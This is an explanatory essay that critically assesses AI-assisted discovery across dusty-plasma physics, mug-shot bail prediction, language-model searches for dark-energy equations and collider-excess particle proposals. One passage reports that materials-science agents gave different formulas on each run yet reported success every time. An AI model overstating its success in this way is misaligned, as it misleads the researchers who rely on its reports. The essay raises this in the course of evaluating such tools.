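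How strongly this agreement supports the estimates depends on which errors they share. Suppose each estimate equals the true mass plus a shared error plus an error of its own. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the shared error. Close agreement therefore shows that the separate errors are small, but the shared error could still be large.

These estimates come from the same recordings and from networks that the team trained together, and they use the same size label. If two spheres of different mass floated at the same average height, both methods would wrongly give them the same mass. We should also expect the estimates to be somewhat correlated, because both are calculated from a sphere's height.

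The equality of the two mass estimates is harder to explain. Training rewarded the networks only for predicting total acceleration, so nothing pushed the drag network's masses to match the pair network's. The two calculations also rely on different physics. If the pressure gauge read 5 per cent too high, the masses from drag would be about 16 per cent too high, while the masses from the pair forces would not change. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the model separated drag from repulsion correctly, though weaker evidence than agreement between two laboratories or two instruments would be.

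Yu and colleagues also report that the masses agree with the sphere sizes seen under an optical microscope. This comparison is more independent because the model doesn't use the microscope image.

### Charge and screening length

The team considers its findings on charge and screening to be new. In the standard theory, spheres of different sizes in the same plasma reach the same voltage, so charge is proportional to diameter, or to mass to the power 1/3. The fitted power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. A sphere 12.8 micrometres across has about 4.1 times the mass of one 8 micrometres across, so it would carry 1.6 times the charge under the standard theory and 3.1 times with a power of 0.80.

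The power rose with gas pressure, which suggests that collisions between ions and gas atoms are involved. But collisions should reduce the charge on large spheres and so bring the power below 1/3, and Yu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The trend comes from five recordings at only three pressures, which also differed in other ways, such as the number of spheres.

Physicists usually treat the screening length as a property of the plasma alone, and in this chamber it should have been 1 to 2 millimetres. The fits gave much shorter lengths, such as 0.42 millimetres for one pair, and a pair of large spheres gave a length almost three times that of a pair of small ones. The team's explanation is that the formula leaves out the wakes. At a distance, a sphere's positive wake partly cancels its negative charge, so the force fades faster than it would from screening alone, and the fitted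 screening length comes out shorter.

The fitted λ is therefore partly a repair to the formula. It isn't an ad hoc patch, because there is separate evidence for the wakes and because the team gave each sphere, rather than each pair, its own value. With 15 spheres, 15 values describe 105 pairs. A 2010 experiment on vibrating dust had also found that the apparent screening length grows with particle size.

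Yu and colleagues argue that since the masses are right, the charges probably are too. This seems hasty, because the ratio of two masses comes from comparing the two accelerations and would be the same whatever formula described the force. The charges do depend on the formula, and the team could see that it did not fit perfectly.

A simulation gives the charges better support. The team simulated spheres with wakes, a charge proportional to mass to the power 1/3 and a screening length that did not depend on size, then analysed their motion in the same way. The analysis recovered the masses and charges well, so it would not report an exponent of 0.80 if the true one were 1/3, at least when real wakes resemble the simulated ones. It also gave a screening length 35 per cent shorter than the simulated one, as the team's explanation implies.

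Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) describes the study as a rare use of AI "to discover new physical laws". That description is generous because theorists had already predicted the non-reciprocal forces, and the paper's new results are departures from two approximations, without a new law to replace them. PNAS later gave the paper one of its six annual prizes, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026), but the prize is not independent confirmation of the measurements. Later dust research also cites the study, including *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026), but that paper uses simulated data and so cannot confirm charges measured in a real chamber. Another laboratory could test the findings directly by measuring the charges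 on spheres of several sizes without using a neural network.

### Finding a feature in a face

The Emory team knew what its hidden numbers should represent because the equations of physics already had terms for mass and charge. Social scientists rarely have such equations. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) started with a network that predicted a decision and had to find out what the network was responding to.

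American judges decide within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant should await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected three years of arrest records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23 per cent of defendants. They trained one network to predict the judge's decision using only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot.

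If we pick one jailed and one released defendant at random, this network gives the jailed one the higher score 62.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A model that also had the defendant's age, gender, charge and criminal record reached 78 per cent. By this measure, the face alone accounts for about 45 per cent of the fuller model's gain over guessing (12.5 of 28 points). By R², its share is about a quarter (0.03 of 0.11). Both R² values are low because individual decisions are hard to predict.

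The network's predictions reflected more than known prejudices. Age, gender, race, skin tone, four traits from earlier psychology research (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness) and people's guesses about whom the judge would jail together explained only 22.3 per cent of the variation in the predictions. Controlling for all of these factors barely weakened the link between the predictions and the judges' decisions.

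To find out what else was in the faces, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network that generates realistic images. They altered a synthetic face until the predicted chance of jail rose or fell, changing as little else as possible. Online participants then looked at pairs of these faces and guessed which had the higher predicted chance. Their guesses were right only slightly more than 50 per cent of the time at first, but nearly 70 per cent with feedback. They then described the difference in their own words. According to Bocconi University, over 30 per cent of them named some version of "well-groomed".

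The researchers did not name the feature themselves because they might have read their own ideas into the faces. A new group of participants then rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. These ratings are a second measurement because the raters judged the photographs by eye, without using the network. The researchers repeated the procedure with faces that differed in predicted risk but not in grooming, and participants named a second feature, "heavy-faced".

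Defendants with either feature were less likely to go to jail. The gaps in jailing rates compare with others in the same data as follows:

| Groups compared | Gap in jailing rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Top and bottom quarters of the network's predictions | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Most and least heavy-faced quarters | 7.0 |
| Most and least well-groomed quarters | 5.5 |
| People arrested for violent and non-violent crimes | 4.8 |
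| Lightest and darkest quarters by skin tone | 4.3 |

Gender was the only known variable that explained more of the network's predictions than the two new features did. But the two features' gaps are only about a third and a quarter of the network's gap, so the network probably responds to much that no one has named yet.

### Data locked away until publication

Ludwig and Mullainathan reported their main results on 9,604 cases that they had not used to train the network. But they had run many models over the years of the project, which might have inflated those results. So they set aside another 19,009 cases and did not touch them until the journal had accepted the paper. The results on these cases have use-novelty in a strict sense, because they could not have influenced the network, the names or the paper's text.

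The test was also harder than a test on a random split. No defendant appeared in both the locked and the unlocked data, and the locked data included the last six months of the period, when judges jailed only about 15 per cent of defendants. The main findings, including those for both named features, were much the same. But all the cases came from one county, so the test can't show whether judges elsewhere respond to faces the same way.

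In *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), a review of how economists should use variables made by AI, Dell and Rambachan recommend this kind of test for any machine-generated hypothesis. If the test data really were untouched, it doesn't matter whether the idea came from an expert or a language model. They count the two facial features as having passed, but call this "only the beginning" because someone still has to define each feature precisely and show that people or machines can measure it accurately.

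### From predictor to cause

A feature can pass every test on held-out data without affecting anyone's decision. Judges see the police report and hear what people say in court, but the network had neither. Suppose that people who struggle with the police tend to look dishevelled in their mug shots, and that judges jail them because the report mentions the struggle. Grooming would then predict jail in the held-out cases as well as in the others even if no judge noticed it, and testing on more cases of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

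Ludwig and Mullainathan say plainly that they have not established causation, but they did test some alternatives. The features did not seem to be mere stand-ins for drug use, mental illness or poverty. Another possibility is that judges use the face as a reasonable clue to risk, and the network's predictions were indeed related to rearrest. To see whether the relation was strong enough, they compared three slopes:

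- the jailing rate rose by 0.70 for each unit of the network's prediction;
- it rose by 0.61 for each unit of predicted rearrest risk;
- rearrest rose by 0.61 for each unit of the network's prediction.

If risk fully explained the judges' response, the last slope would be 0.70 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.14, nearly twice the measured value. The comparison is rough because only released defendants can be rearrested, and police may also respond to appearance when they decide whom to arrest.

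The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment in which participants played the judge. They read criminal records alongside mug shots that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. Participants chose jail more often for the less groomed and less heavy faces. Because chance decided which face went with which record, no fact about the case, such as a police report, could explain the difference. The experiment shows that such changes in a face can sway this kind of decision, but not how much they sway trained judges with a real defendant in front of them.

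### Whether the name fits

The correlation between people's ratings and the network's predictions shows that grooming overlaps with what the network uses, but the two may not be the same. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) criticises a study in which a network seemed to tell criminals' faces from other people's. "Criminality" may have been the wrong name for what that network learned. The criminals' pictures were digitised prints of mug shots and the others came from different sources, so the network could have been detecting the file format or whether a picture was a photograph of a photograph.

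The mug-shot study is much less exposed to this problem, because the same sheriff's office photographed both the jailed and the released defendants against a grey background. Ludwig and Mullainathan also claim to predict what judges do, not that a face reveals criminal character. But "well-groomed" covers tidiness, cleanliness and more, and the network may respond to only one of these, or to something that usually goes with them. Altering only the hair in a photograph, and then only the clothing, would show which alterations change the prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan also accept that their procedure can only find features that people already have words for. If the network had picked up something entirely new, participants would have given it the nearest familiar name.

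Dell and Rambachan use a 1955 proposal by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl to decide whether a measure captures what it is named for. Under that proposal, researchers should use theory to specify what the measure ought to correlate with, what it ought to be distinct from and how stable it should be. Ratings of grooming, for instance, should rise after a haircut and should not just repeat ratings of attractiveness. Some evidence already suggests that the two ratings are distinct, since grooming still predicted the judges' decisions after the researchers controlled for attractiveness and the other known traits.

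Researchers could now ask language models instead of people to rate the photographs, but Dell and Rambachan warn that agreement among several models is weak evidence, because the models have similar designs and overlapping training data and so tend to make the same mistakes. This is the same problem of shared error as with the two dust masses, and it is probably worse here because the models would not even be using different physics. Researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they word the instructions. The review cites a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues, who repeated labelling tasks from 21 published papers and found that a few rewordings of the prompt could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

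They favour checking a random sample against a written definition and correcting for the errors. Suppose a model labels 40 per cent of 50,000 photographs as well-groomed. Trained raters then label a random sample of 1,000 and find 35 per cent well-groomed, compared with the model's 42 per cent. The model overstates the share by 7 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 33 per cent. This works even if nobody understands why the model errs. But it corrects the model towards the raters' definition of grooming, and only experiments on the original network can show whether it was using that definition.

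## Dark-energy equations proposed by a language model

Ludwig and Mullainathan could hold back some of their court cases for a final test. Cosmologists seldom can, because they have only one universe to observe and they all analyse the same few public surveys of it. In 2026 two teams used language models to study dark energy with data that many people had already analysed. One team searched for formulas that describe how dark energy behaves, and the other for theories that would explain it.

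### Dark energy and its equation of state

In early 1998 two groups of astronomers announced that supernovae, or exploding stars, seemed to be racing away from us, as if something were pushing the universe apart. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that only a few dozen people had signed up for a workshop on "missing energy" before the announcement, and that everyone wanted to come afterwards. Physicists call the cause of this apparent push dark energy. It makes up about 70 per cent of the energy in the universe today, and nobody knows what it is.

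The equation of state of dark energy, w, is its pressure divided by its energy density. If w is −1, dark energy is a cosmological constant, and its density stays the same as space expands. If w is above −1, its density falls. For example, when w is −0.9, the density falls by about 19 per cent each time distances in the universe double. If w is below −1, the density rises as space expands, and physicists call the dark energy phantom.

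The leading theory of cosmology assumes a cosmological constant. To test this, cosmologists let w change over time, usually in the form

w(z) = w₀ + wₐ × z/(1 + z).

Here z is redshift. Light from redshift z has stretched by a factor of 1 + z on its way to us, so a higher z means an earlier time. The value of w is w₀ today and approaches w₀ + wₐ in the distant past. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. Cosmologists call this form CPL, after Michel Chevallier and David Polarski, who published it in 2001, and Eric Linder, who did so in 2003.

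Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, fitted CPL to data from 2,884 supernovae, the cosmic microwave background (radiation left over from the early universe) and baryon acoustic oscillations (BAO), a typical spacing between galaxies that serves as a ruler. They found w₀ of about −0.86 and wₐ of about −0.60, so dark energy would have been phantom before a redshift of about 0.3. CPL fits better than a cosmological constant by 3.3 standard deviations (3.3σ), a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 1,000 tries. A Bayesian comparison, which also penalises CPL for its flexibility, favours it only weakly.

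CPL is a convenient curve that isn't derived from a theory, so another curve might do better. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five standard two-parameter curves, including CPL, and found preferences of 2.1σ to 3.7σ for changing dark energy, depending on the curve and the supernova sample.

### Proposal, fit, critic and memory

In *Physics-guided discovery of dynamical dark-energy equations of state through iterative AI reasoning*, Bom, Fraga and colleagues (2026) used the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose new formulas for w(z), the dark-energy equation of state. Each proposal consisted of a formula, written as computer code, and a physical rationale. The prompt included six passages from a library of about 7,000 papers on dark energy, the five best earlier proposals, and sometimes a few weaker ones for variety.

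Ordinary software then fitted each formula to the data and calculated χ², the sum of the squared misfits after allowing for the expected errors. A lower χ² means a better fit, and a drop of 2 equals a gain of 1 in log-likelihood. A second language model, GPT-5.1 mini, acted as a critic, scoring the formula and its rationale for physical plausibility, novelty, clarity, numerical stability and correct code, and suggesting changes. The team ranked the proposals by multiplying the fit score by the critic's score, and included the top ones in later prompts.

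The loop produced about 3,000 candidates. Human experts inspected the best 25 for coding faults and unstable behaviour, and rejected none. All 25 had fitted the search data better than CPL. The team then compared them with CPL on fuller data, using a stricter statistic, and kept only those that came within about one unit of CPL's score. Two did, and the team calls them AI 1 and AI 2. The other 23 fell clearly behind CPL, so beating it on the search data was weak evidence that a candidate would do well in the stricter comparison.

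The formula for AI 1 is

w(z) = −1 − w₀x + wₐx² − w₀wₐ, where x = z²/(1 + z²).

The variable x rises from 0 today towards 1 in the distant past. w₀ and wₐ no longer mean what they do in CPL. AI 2 is CPL with its second term multiplied by a factor that falls towards zero at high redshift, so w returns to w₀.

Qwen added the last term of AI 1, −w₀wₐ, for bad reasons. Earlier proposals had made w exactly −1 today. Qwen's rationale described this as a fault, and the new term was meant to push w below −1 today, supposedly to account for the present acceleration. The rationale also required w to be above −1 in the distant past, to prevent acceleration then. But a cosmological constant (w = −1) already makes the expansion accelerate, and phantom dark energy (w below −1) was less dense in the past, so it would not have sped up the early universe. When the team fitted AI 1 to real data, w came out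 above −1 today and below −1 in the past, the reverse of what the rationale required.

The formula was therefore kept without its rationale. The critic had identified part of the problem, describing the added term as "an ad hoc algebraic fix". It gave AI 1 a score of 0.50 and AI 2 a score of 0.70, and commented that one of the exponents in AI 2 was arbitrary. Bom and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these exchanges, since readers could not have known from the final formula alone where the term came from.

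### Two trials on invented universes

Before using real data, the team tested the loop on a simulated universe with a deliberately strange equation of state, w = −5/(1 + z²). None of the more than 1,000 candidates was the true formula, but two came close to it in Bayesian evidence, which is the probability a model assigns to the data, averaged over all the parameter values the model allows. The two candidates' log evidence was 1.55 and 2.24 below the true formula's, while CPL's was 6.97 below.

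The better of the two also estimated the simulated universe's share of matter accurately, at 0.61 against a true value of 0.60, whereas CPL gave 0.81. The loop can therefore find unfamiliar curves when the data require them. But both of these wrong formulas fitted the simulated supernovae slightly better than the true formula did, with mean squared errors of 0.034 and 0.033 against 0.037. A search of this kind can therefore recover how a universe expanded without finding the law behind the expansion.

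The second trial used data simulated from CPL to see whether the loop would promote a new formula when the standard one was correct. In 1,000 attempts, the best candidate's χ² was more than ten times higher than CPL's. Bom and colleagues take this as a sign that the loop does not promote new formulas without cause.

A gap that large is suspicious, however. The team based the simulated universe on CPL's best fit to real data, and on real data both AI 1 and AI 2 come within three units of CPL's χ² in every comparison. Even a plain cosmological constant comes fairly close. If none of the 1,000 attempts came close to CPL on the simulated data, the search probably went badly there, and a failed search is weak evidence of how often a successful one finds spurious formulas.

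### The two survivors against CPL

For the final comparison, the team always combined microwave background data from the Planck satellite with one of two sets of BAO measurements, either an older collection of angles on the sky or the newer results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). They added one of three supernova samples (Pantheon+, Union3 or DESY5) or none. The table gives each formula's lead over CPL in the logarithm of the evidence, calculated from the team's results. A lead of 1 means the formula makes the data about 2.7 times as probable as CPL does.

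| Data used with Planck | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Angular BAO | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Angular BAO and Pantheon+ | +1.21 | −0.05 |
| Angular BAO and Union3 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| Angular BAO and DESY5 | −1.35 | +0.42 |
| DESI | −2.48 | −0.44 |
| DESI and Pantheon+ | +2.45 | −0.85 |
| DESI and Union3 | +1.50 | −0.40 |
| DESI and DESY5 | −0.17 | −0.42 |

AI 1 leads in three of the eight rows and AI 2 in two, always by less than half a unit. AI 1's best result comes from DESI and Pantheon+, where it was the only one of six formulas to beat a cosmological constant. Without the Pantheon+ supernovae, AI 1 trails CPL by about the same margin as it leads CPL with them.

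The best fits of AI 1 and CPL to DESI, Pantheon+ and Planck are almost equally good, with χ² values 0.18 apart. AI 1's lead therefore comes from the averaging, because a larger share of its allowed parameter values fits well. That share depends on the range the team allowed, −3 to 3 for both parameters. Bom and colleagues point out that this range is wider than CPL's, which counts against AI 1. But no theory contains these parameters, so there is no physical basis for choosing their range.

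The team also converts the evidence into σ. In one row, AI 2 beats a cosmological constant by 5.3σ, but CPL does so by 5.2σ, so the result provides almost no support for the new formula in particular. Bom and colleagues warn that none of these values is a detection significance and that the comparisons are "not trials-corrected", meaning they don't account for the thousands of formulas tried.

### Data used more than once

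Every row of the table in Bom and colleagues' paper includes data that had already helped to choose the formulas, although they write that their analysis separates discovery from validation. The search used Pantheon+, the angular BAO measurements and two numbers that summarise the microwave background. The final two formulas were chosen using DESY5, DESI and the full Planck data. The table combines these same data sets in different ways.

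The last row is the clearest case, because the team kept AI 1 and AI 2 for staying close to CPL on DESI, DESY5 and Planck. Their closeness to CPL on those data therefore doesn't test them. Union3 is the only sample that neither selection rule used, but Wang and colleagues note that 1,363 of its 2,087 supernovae are also in Pantheon+. AI 1 leads CPL three times, each time with Union3 or Pantheon+, and trails it both times with DESY5, most of whose supernovae are not in Pantheon+.

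AI 1's leads are too small to rule out chance, though this doesn't show that they are due to chance. The search penalty for picking one formula out of 3,000 is about 8.0, and AI 1's largest lead is 2.45. Many of the 3,000 were probably variations on one another, but the penalty for even 12 independent candidates would cancel the lead. CPL needs no such penalty because its inventors published it long before these surveys reported their results. The number of candidates is even harder to count because the 7,000 papers in the library probably include other people's attempts to fit the same data.

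According to *Calibration-independent consistency test of BAO and SNIa data* (2026), DESY5's distances disagreed with DESI's by about 3σ near redshift 1, while the other supernova samples agreed with DESI. In November 2025, *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025) presented a recalibrated DESY5 sample that agreed better with the other data. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) reports that the recalibration reduced the preference for changing dark energy from 4.2σ to 3.2σ. *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) finds no Bayesian evidence for changing dark energy using the recalibrated sample with DESI and microwave background data.

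Bom and colleagues nevertheless used the original DESY5 to choose their final two formulas. They may therefore have chosen formulas that partly fit a calibration error, and might have chosen a different pair with the corrected sample. Calibration is unlikely to explain everything, though, since Camilleri and colleagues still find 3.3σ with recalibrated supernovae.

### What would turn a formula into a posit

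Bom and colleagues call their equations phenomenological, meaning that the equations describe how dark energy behaves but not what it is. Neither equation follows from a field, a particle or a change to the law of gravity. In this respect they resemble the bare claim that Mercury's perihelion advances by an extra 38 arcseconds per century. The same is true of CPL, but cosmologists use it to look for departures from a cosmological constant, not to explain them.

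A formula would become a posit if someone derived it from a field or mechanism with consequences beyond the expansion of the universe. The obvious consequence to check is the growth of structure, in which gravity gathers matter into galaxies and clusters while the expansion works against it. Two theories with the same w(z), and so the same expansion, can make matter clump at different rates if one of them changes gravity. Astronomers can measure the clumping by weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the matter in front of them. Bom and colleagues name the growth of structure and stability checks as the next additions to their search.

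Both formulas would be difficult to derive from a physical theory because in their best fits w crosses −1, and the simplest kind of field cannot do this and remain stable. The theory would need several fields, an unusual kind of field or a modified law of gravity.

Researchers are using the growth of cosmic structure to test changing dark energy in general. *DDELenS* (2026) simulates weak lensing in universes that follow CPL. It also cites a joint Dark Energy Survey analysis of supernovae, BAO, lensing and galaxy clustering that found a 2.2σ preference for changing dark energy, or 3.0σ with DESI and microwave background data added. *Constraining Dynamical Dark Energy with Tomographic Galaxy and CMB Weak Lensing* (2026) estimates that future lensing surveys could raise the 3.0σ preference to about 5.2σ if today's best-fit values are right, and calls this estimate optimistic. A 5.2σ preference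 would be strong evidence against a cosmological constant, but it wouldn't show whether AI 1 is better than CPL.

To test AI 1, someone could fix the formula and its parameter values now and compare its predictions with CPL's on surveys that have not yet released their results. The redshift at which w crosses −1 would be worth measuring because it differs between the formulas. Across the eight data combinations, the crossing falls between 0.50 and 0.75 for AI 1 and between 0.26 and 0.52 for AI 2. The two formulas give similar values for when the expansion began to accelerate, so measuring that more precisely would not help tell them apart. Even if AI 1 made the best predictions, that would support it only as a description of the expansion, whose cause would still be unknown.

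### Searching for theories instead of formulas

*CosmoAgent* (Alexander, Gouskos and colleagues, 2026) searches for theories that could produce the curves, rather than for the curves themselves. The system builds Lagrangians, expressions from which physicists can derive a theory's equations of motion, using up to two new fields and a list of 141 terms. A language model chooses which candidate to try next, and ordinary software derives the equations, discards theories that fail certain physical checks and fits the rest to DESI's measurements and the recalibrated DESY5 supernovae.

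The team ran the search with eight language models, each trying 1,000 theories. Seven arrived at the same best theory, quintessence with a simple quadratic energy term. Quintessence is a field that fills space and changes slowly, and physicists have studied it since 1988. The best version scores about 1.7 units better than a cosmological constant on the Akaike information criterion and about 3.8 units worse on the Bayesian information criterion. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the data do not establish a preference for it.

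CPL fits the same expansion data almost exactly as well as the field, only 0.08 units behind on Akaike's score, so these data can't distinguish between them. But the field theory makes many more predictions that could be wrong. In the best fit, the field supplies 17.5 per cent of the universe's energy at redshift 2.33, where a cosmological constant would supply about 6 per cent. This should leave traces in the microwave background and in the growth of structure. The field's equation of state also cannot cross −1, so the theory is false if dark energy was phantom in the past, as in Camilleri and colleagues' best fit. AI 1 can cross −1 in either direction, depending on its parameters, so it could fit either result.

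Theories can also fail for reasons unrelated to fit. In a separate search, one of the models found a theory in which a field sets the strength of gravity. The theory had a regular expansion history and passed the first round of checks, although it fitted the data worse than a cosmological constant. A later check showed that one of its fields would have negative kinetic energy at the fitted values, which makes a theory unstable. This check requires a theory, so it can't be applied to a formula alone.

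A Lagrangian can be equivalent to a simpler one. The Claude Sonnet 5 run's closest fit contained an extra term that disappears when the field is measured in different units, so the software had penalized the theory for a redundant parameter. Counting distinct formulas is therefore a poor way to count distinct posits. The same caution applies to the 1,099 candidates, out of 8,000, that beat a cosmological constant on Akaike's score, since many were the same theory and all used the same data.

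Alexander and colleagues' control for false discoveries is more informative than Bom and colleagues' trial with CPL. Alexander's team simulated data from a cosmological constant and ran the search on 250 theories. The best theory lowered χ² by 1.3, less than the 4 needed to offset its two extra parameters, so the search promoted none of them. The search clearly worked this time, because it found theories that fitted about as well as the true model. But the team ran only one simulation, with a much smaller search, and they say it cannot give a false-discovery rate for all 8,000 proposals. They also acknowledge that neither of their scores includes a search penalty, and suggest using minimum description length to fix this.

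Quintessence arguably warrants a smaller penalty than AI 1. Fatollahi and Alishahi would admit a model only if there is some reason to consider it besides the current data, and physicists had such reasons for quintessence decades before these surveys. The agreement among seven runs adds little to the case for quintessence, because the runs shared data and software, and the idea is surely in all the models' training text.

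### A wrong equation with an excellent fit

In cosmology nobody knows the right formula, so nobody can check how far good fits mislead. Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026), in *From Data to Theory*, tested agents on problems from materials science where the answer is mostly known. One was Kuhn's equation, which relates the energy gap of a chain-like molecule, roughly the energy needed to excite one of its electrons, to the molecule's length:

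gap = h²(N + 1) ÷ (8mL²) + V₀(1 − 1/N).

N is the number of electrons shared along the chain, L is the chain's length, h is Planck's constant and m is the electron's mass. The agent has to fit V₀, the gap of an infinitely long chain.

The researchers gave the agents a paper containing the equation. An agent using GPT-5 extracted it correctly, and its fit had an R² of 0.9770. An agent using GPT-4 left out the factor (1 − 1/N), and its fit had an R² of 0.9764. The factor is close to 1 for the molecules in the data, so a small change in V₀, from 1.62 to 1.60 electronvolts, compensates for the omission.

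When the GPT-5 agent had to recall the equation without the paper, it produced the same incomplete version that GPT-4 had extracted, but its fit had an R² of 0.9712. The gap between the two scores for this wrong equation is almost nine times the gap between the scores of the right and wrong equations. Some detail of how the agents did the fitting evidently affected the score more than whether the equation was correct.

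Shorter molecules would reveal the missing factor. For a single ring with six shared electrons, the factor is 5/6, and the two equations would differ by about 0.25 electronvolts, roughly eight times the typical error of either fit. As with AI 1 and CPL, a useful test needs data where the formulas disagree, because both would fit more data of the original kind almost equally well.

Alfred and Sundararaghavan also asked the agents how stretching or compressing such molecules changes the gap, a question with no accepted equation. The agents produced different formulas from one run to the next and reported success each time. Repeating a search is an easy way to catch this instability, but a formula may recur only because it appeared often in the model's training text.

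## New particles proposed for collider excesses

Particle physicists can sometimes repeat a measurement within months, while cosmologists may wait years for a new survey to test a dark-energy formula. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the ATLAS and CMS detectors record what comes out of high-energy proton collisions. Physicists sort the collisions by type and compare the count of each type with the background, which is the number the Standard Model predicts. An excess is a count above the background. It may come from a new particle, an error in the background estimate, or chance.

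### Local and global significance

If a heavy new particle decays into two photons, physicists can calculate its mass from the photons' energies and directions. When they do the same calculation for ordinary photon pairs, the number of pairs falls smoothly as the mass increases, so pairs from the new particle would appear as a bump at its mass.

The local significance of a bump measures how unlikely the background is to produce an excess that large at that mass. Particle physicists count only upward fluctuations, so 3σ means odds of about 1 in 740, and 5σ, the usual standard for a discovery, means about 1 in 3.5 million. But they look for bumps at many masses, and a fluctuation at any of them would catch their attention. Global significance accounts for this by measuring how unlikely the background is to produce an equally striking bump anywhere in the search.

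In *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2016) calculated the global significance by simulating many data sets with no new particle. It found the most significant bump in each, at any mass or width, and compared these bumps with the one in the real data. The real bump had a local significance of 3.9σ, or about 1 in 21,000, but a global significance of only 2.1σ, or about 1 in 56. Searching so widely made a false alarm about 370 times more likely. This factor is another form of search penalty, equal to about 5.9 on the logarithmic scale used earlier.

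The size of the correction depends on what counts as one search. Strumia (2016), in *Interpreting the 750 GeV digamma excess*, estimates that a similar bump could have appeared in about 100 other places in the same data. The number rises to 1,000 if we include similar data sets, and to 10,000 with the searches of past decades. With 10,000 places to look, a local excess of 4σ would appear by chance in at least one of them about 27 per cent of the time.

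### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported an excess of photon pairs with masses near 750 GeV, about 800 times the mass of a proton. The local significance was 3.6σ in ATLAS and 2.6σ in CMS. The excess consisted of very few collisions. In its final analysis, ATLAS counted 31 photon pairs between 700 and 840 GeV, where its background estimates imply roughly 14.

*First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) called the two bumps "strong evidence for new physics". Their agreement justified interest, because once one experiment has picked out a mass, an excess at the same mass in the other needs much less correction for the number of masses searched. But the evidence was weaker than the local significances suggested. CMS's bump reached a local significance of 3.4σ when the team added older data, and *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond*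 (2016) gives its global significance as 1.6σ.

*The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* (2016) found that the local significance of ATLAS's excess fell from 3.9σ to 2σ with a different background curve. The choice of curve probably doesn't explain the whole excess, though, because a separate estimate based largely on theory gave nearly the same background as ATLAS's curve between 720 and 780 GeV (6.7 photon pairs, compared with 6.8).

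Theorists published explanations without waiting for more data. Strumia's review, from May 2016, cites about 370 papers, and Agrawal, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *The FERMIACC*, put the eventual total above 500. Many of the papers used what Strumia calls "the everybody's model", in which heavier charged particles allow a neutral particle at 750 GeV to decay into photons.

In 2016 CMS collected about four times as much data as in 2015. If the 2015 excess had come from a particle, the new data alone should have shown a bump about twice as significant, at nearly 6σ. The CMS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, reported no excess near 750 GeV. Adding the new data reduced the local significance there from 2.9σ to 0.8σ. ATLAS's bump did not reappear either, according to *High mass searches in CMS and ATLAS* (2017). This was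 a clean test because physicists already knew which mass to check, so they did not need to correct for searching many masses.

The largest bump in CMS's new data was at 620 GeV, with a local significance of 2.4σ to 2.7σ, depending on the type of particle assumed. Its global significance was below 1σ, so a bump of that size somewhere in the search was unremarkable.

### How FERMIACC proposes particles

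Agrawal and colleagues used the 750 GeV excess as the first example for FERMIACC, a system of agents that run on OpenAI's language models. Given an experimental paper, the system works as follows:

1. An agent reads the paper and proposes new particles, with their masses, charges and interactions, to explain an excess.
2. A critic grades the proposal, and a patching agent makes the smallest changes the critic asks for. They repeat this until the proposal passes, fails or runs out of attempts.
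3. Standard physics software checks that the theory is mathematically valid, then simulates collisions and the detector's response to them.
4. Other agents write code that applies the paper's rules for selecting collisions, and the system compares the simulated signal with the published counts.

The critic grades each proposal on six criteria:

- grounding in the experimental paper;
- novelty compared with the paper and with earlier proposals in a database;
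- physical consistency;
- specificity;
- compatibility with the simulation software;
- an order-of-magnitude justification for every mass and coupling (the strength of an interaction).

The lowest grade on the six criteria decides the outcome. A proposal can pass all six without correctly predicting anything outside the paper it explains. The grounding criterion covers only that paper, and the novelty criterion measures difference from other explanations, not evidence. Physical consistency comes closest to an outside check, but physicists can write many consistent theories about particles that don't exist.

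Other systems that generate hypotheses have the same limitation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that nobody can check whether a new hypothesis is true when a system proposes it, so a person or a language model rates its novelty and plausibility instead. The survey distinguishes ideas that a judge considers new from ideas that later prove both new and true.

Agrawal and colleagues included the last criterion to prevent the system from choosing values "ad hoc". The criterion rules out arbitrary numbers, but a number taken from the excess itself counts as justified.

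### A pseudoscalar and a heavy quark

One proposal for the CMS excess posits two particles. A is a pseudoscalar, a spinless particle whose field changes sign under mirror reflection, and T is a heavy quark. Gluons, the carriers of the strong force, collide and produce A, which sometimes decays into two photons. T makes both steps possible because it interacts with A, with gluons and with photons. The system set the main values as follows:

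| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of A | 750 GeV | The position of the bump |
| Mass of T | 1,200 GeV | Too heavy for A to decay into a pair of Ts |
| Coupling of A to T | 10 | The production rate needed |
| Coupling of A to gluons | 0.00003 per GeV | Calculated from the coupling of A to T |
| Coupling that gives photons | 0.000009 per GeV | Calculated from the coupling of A to T |

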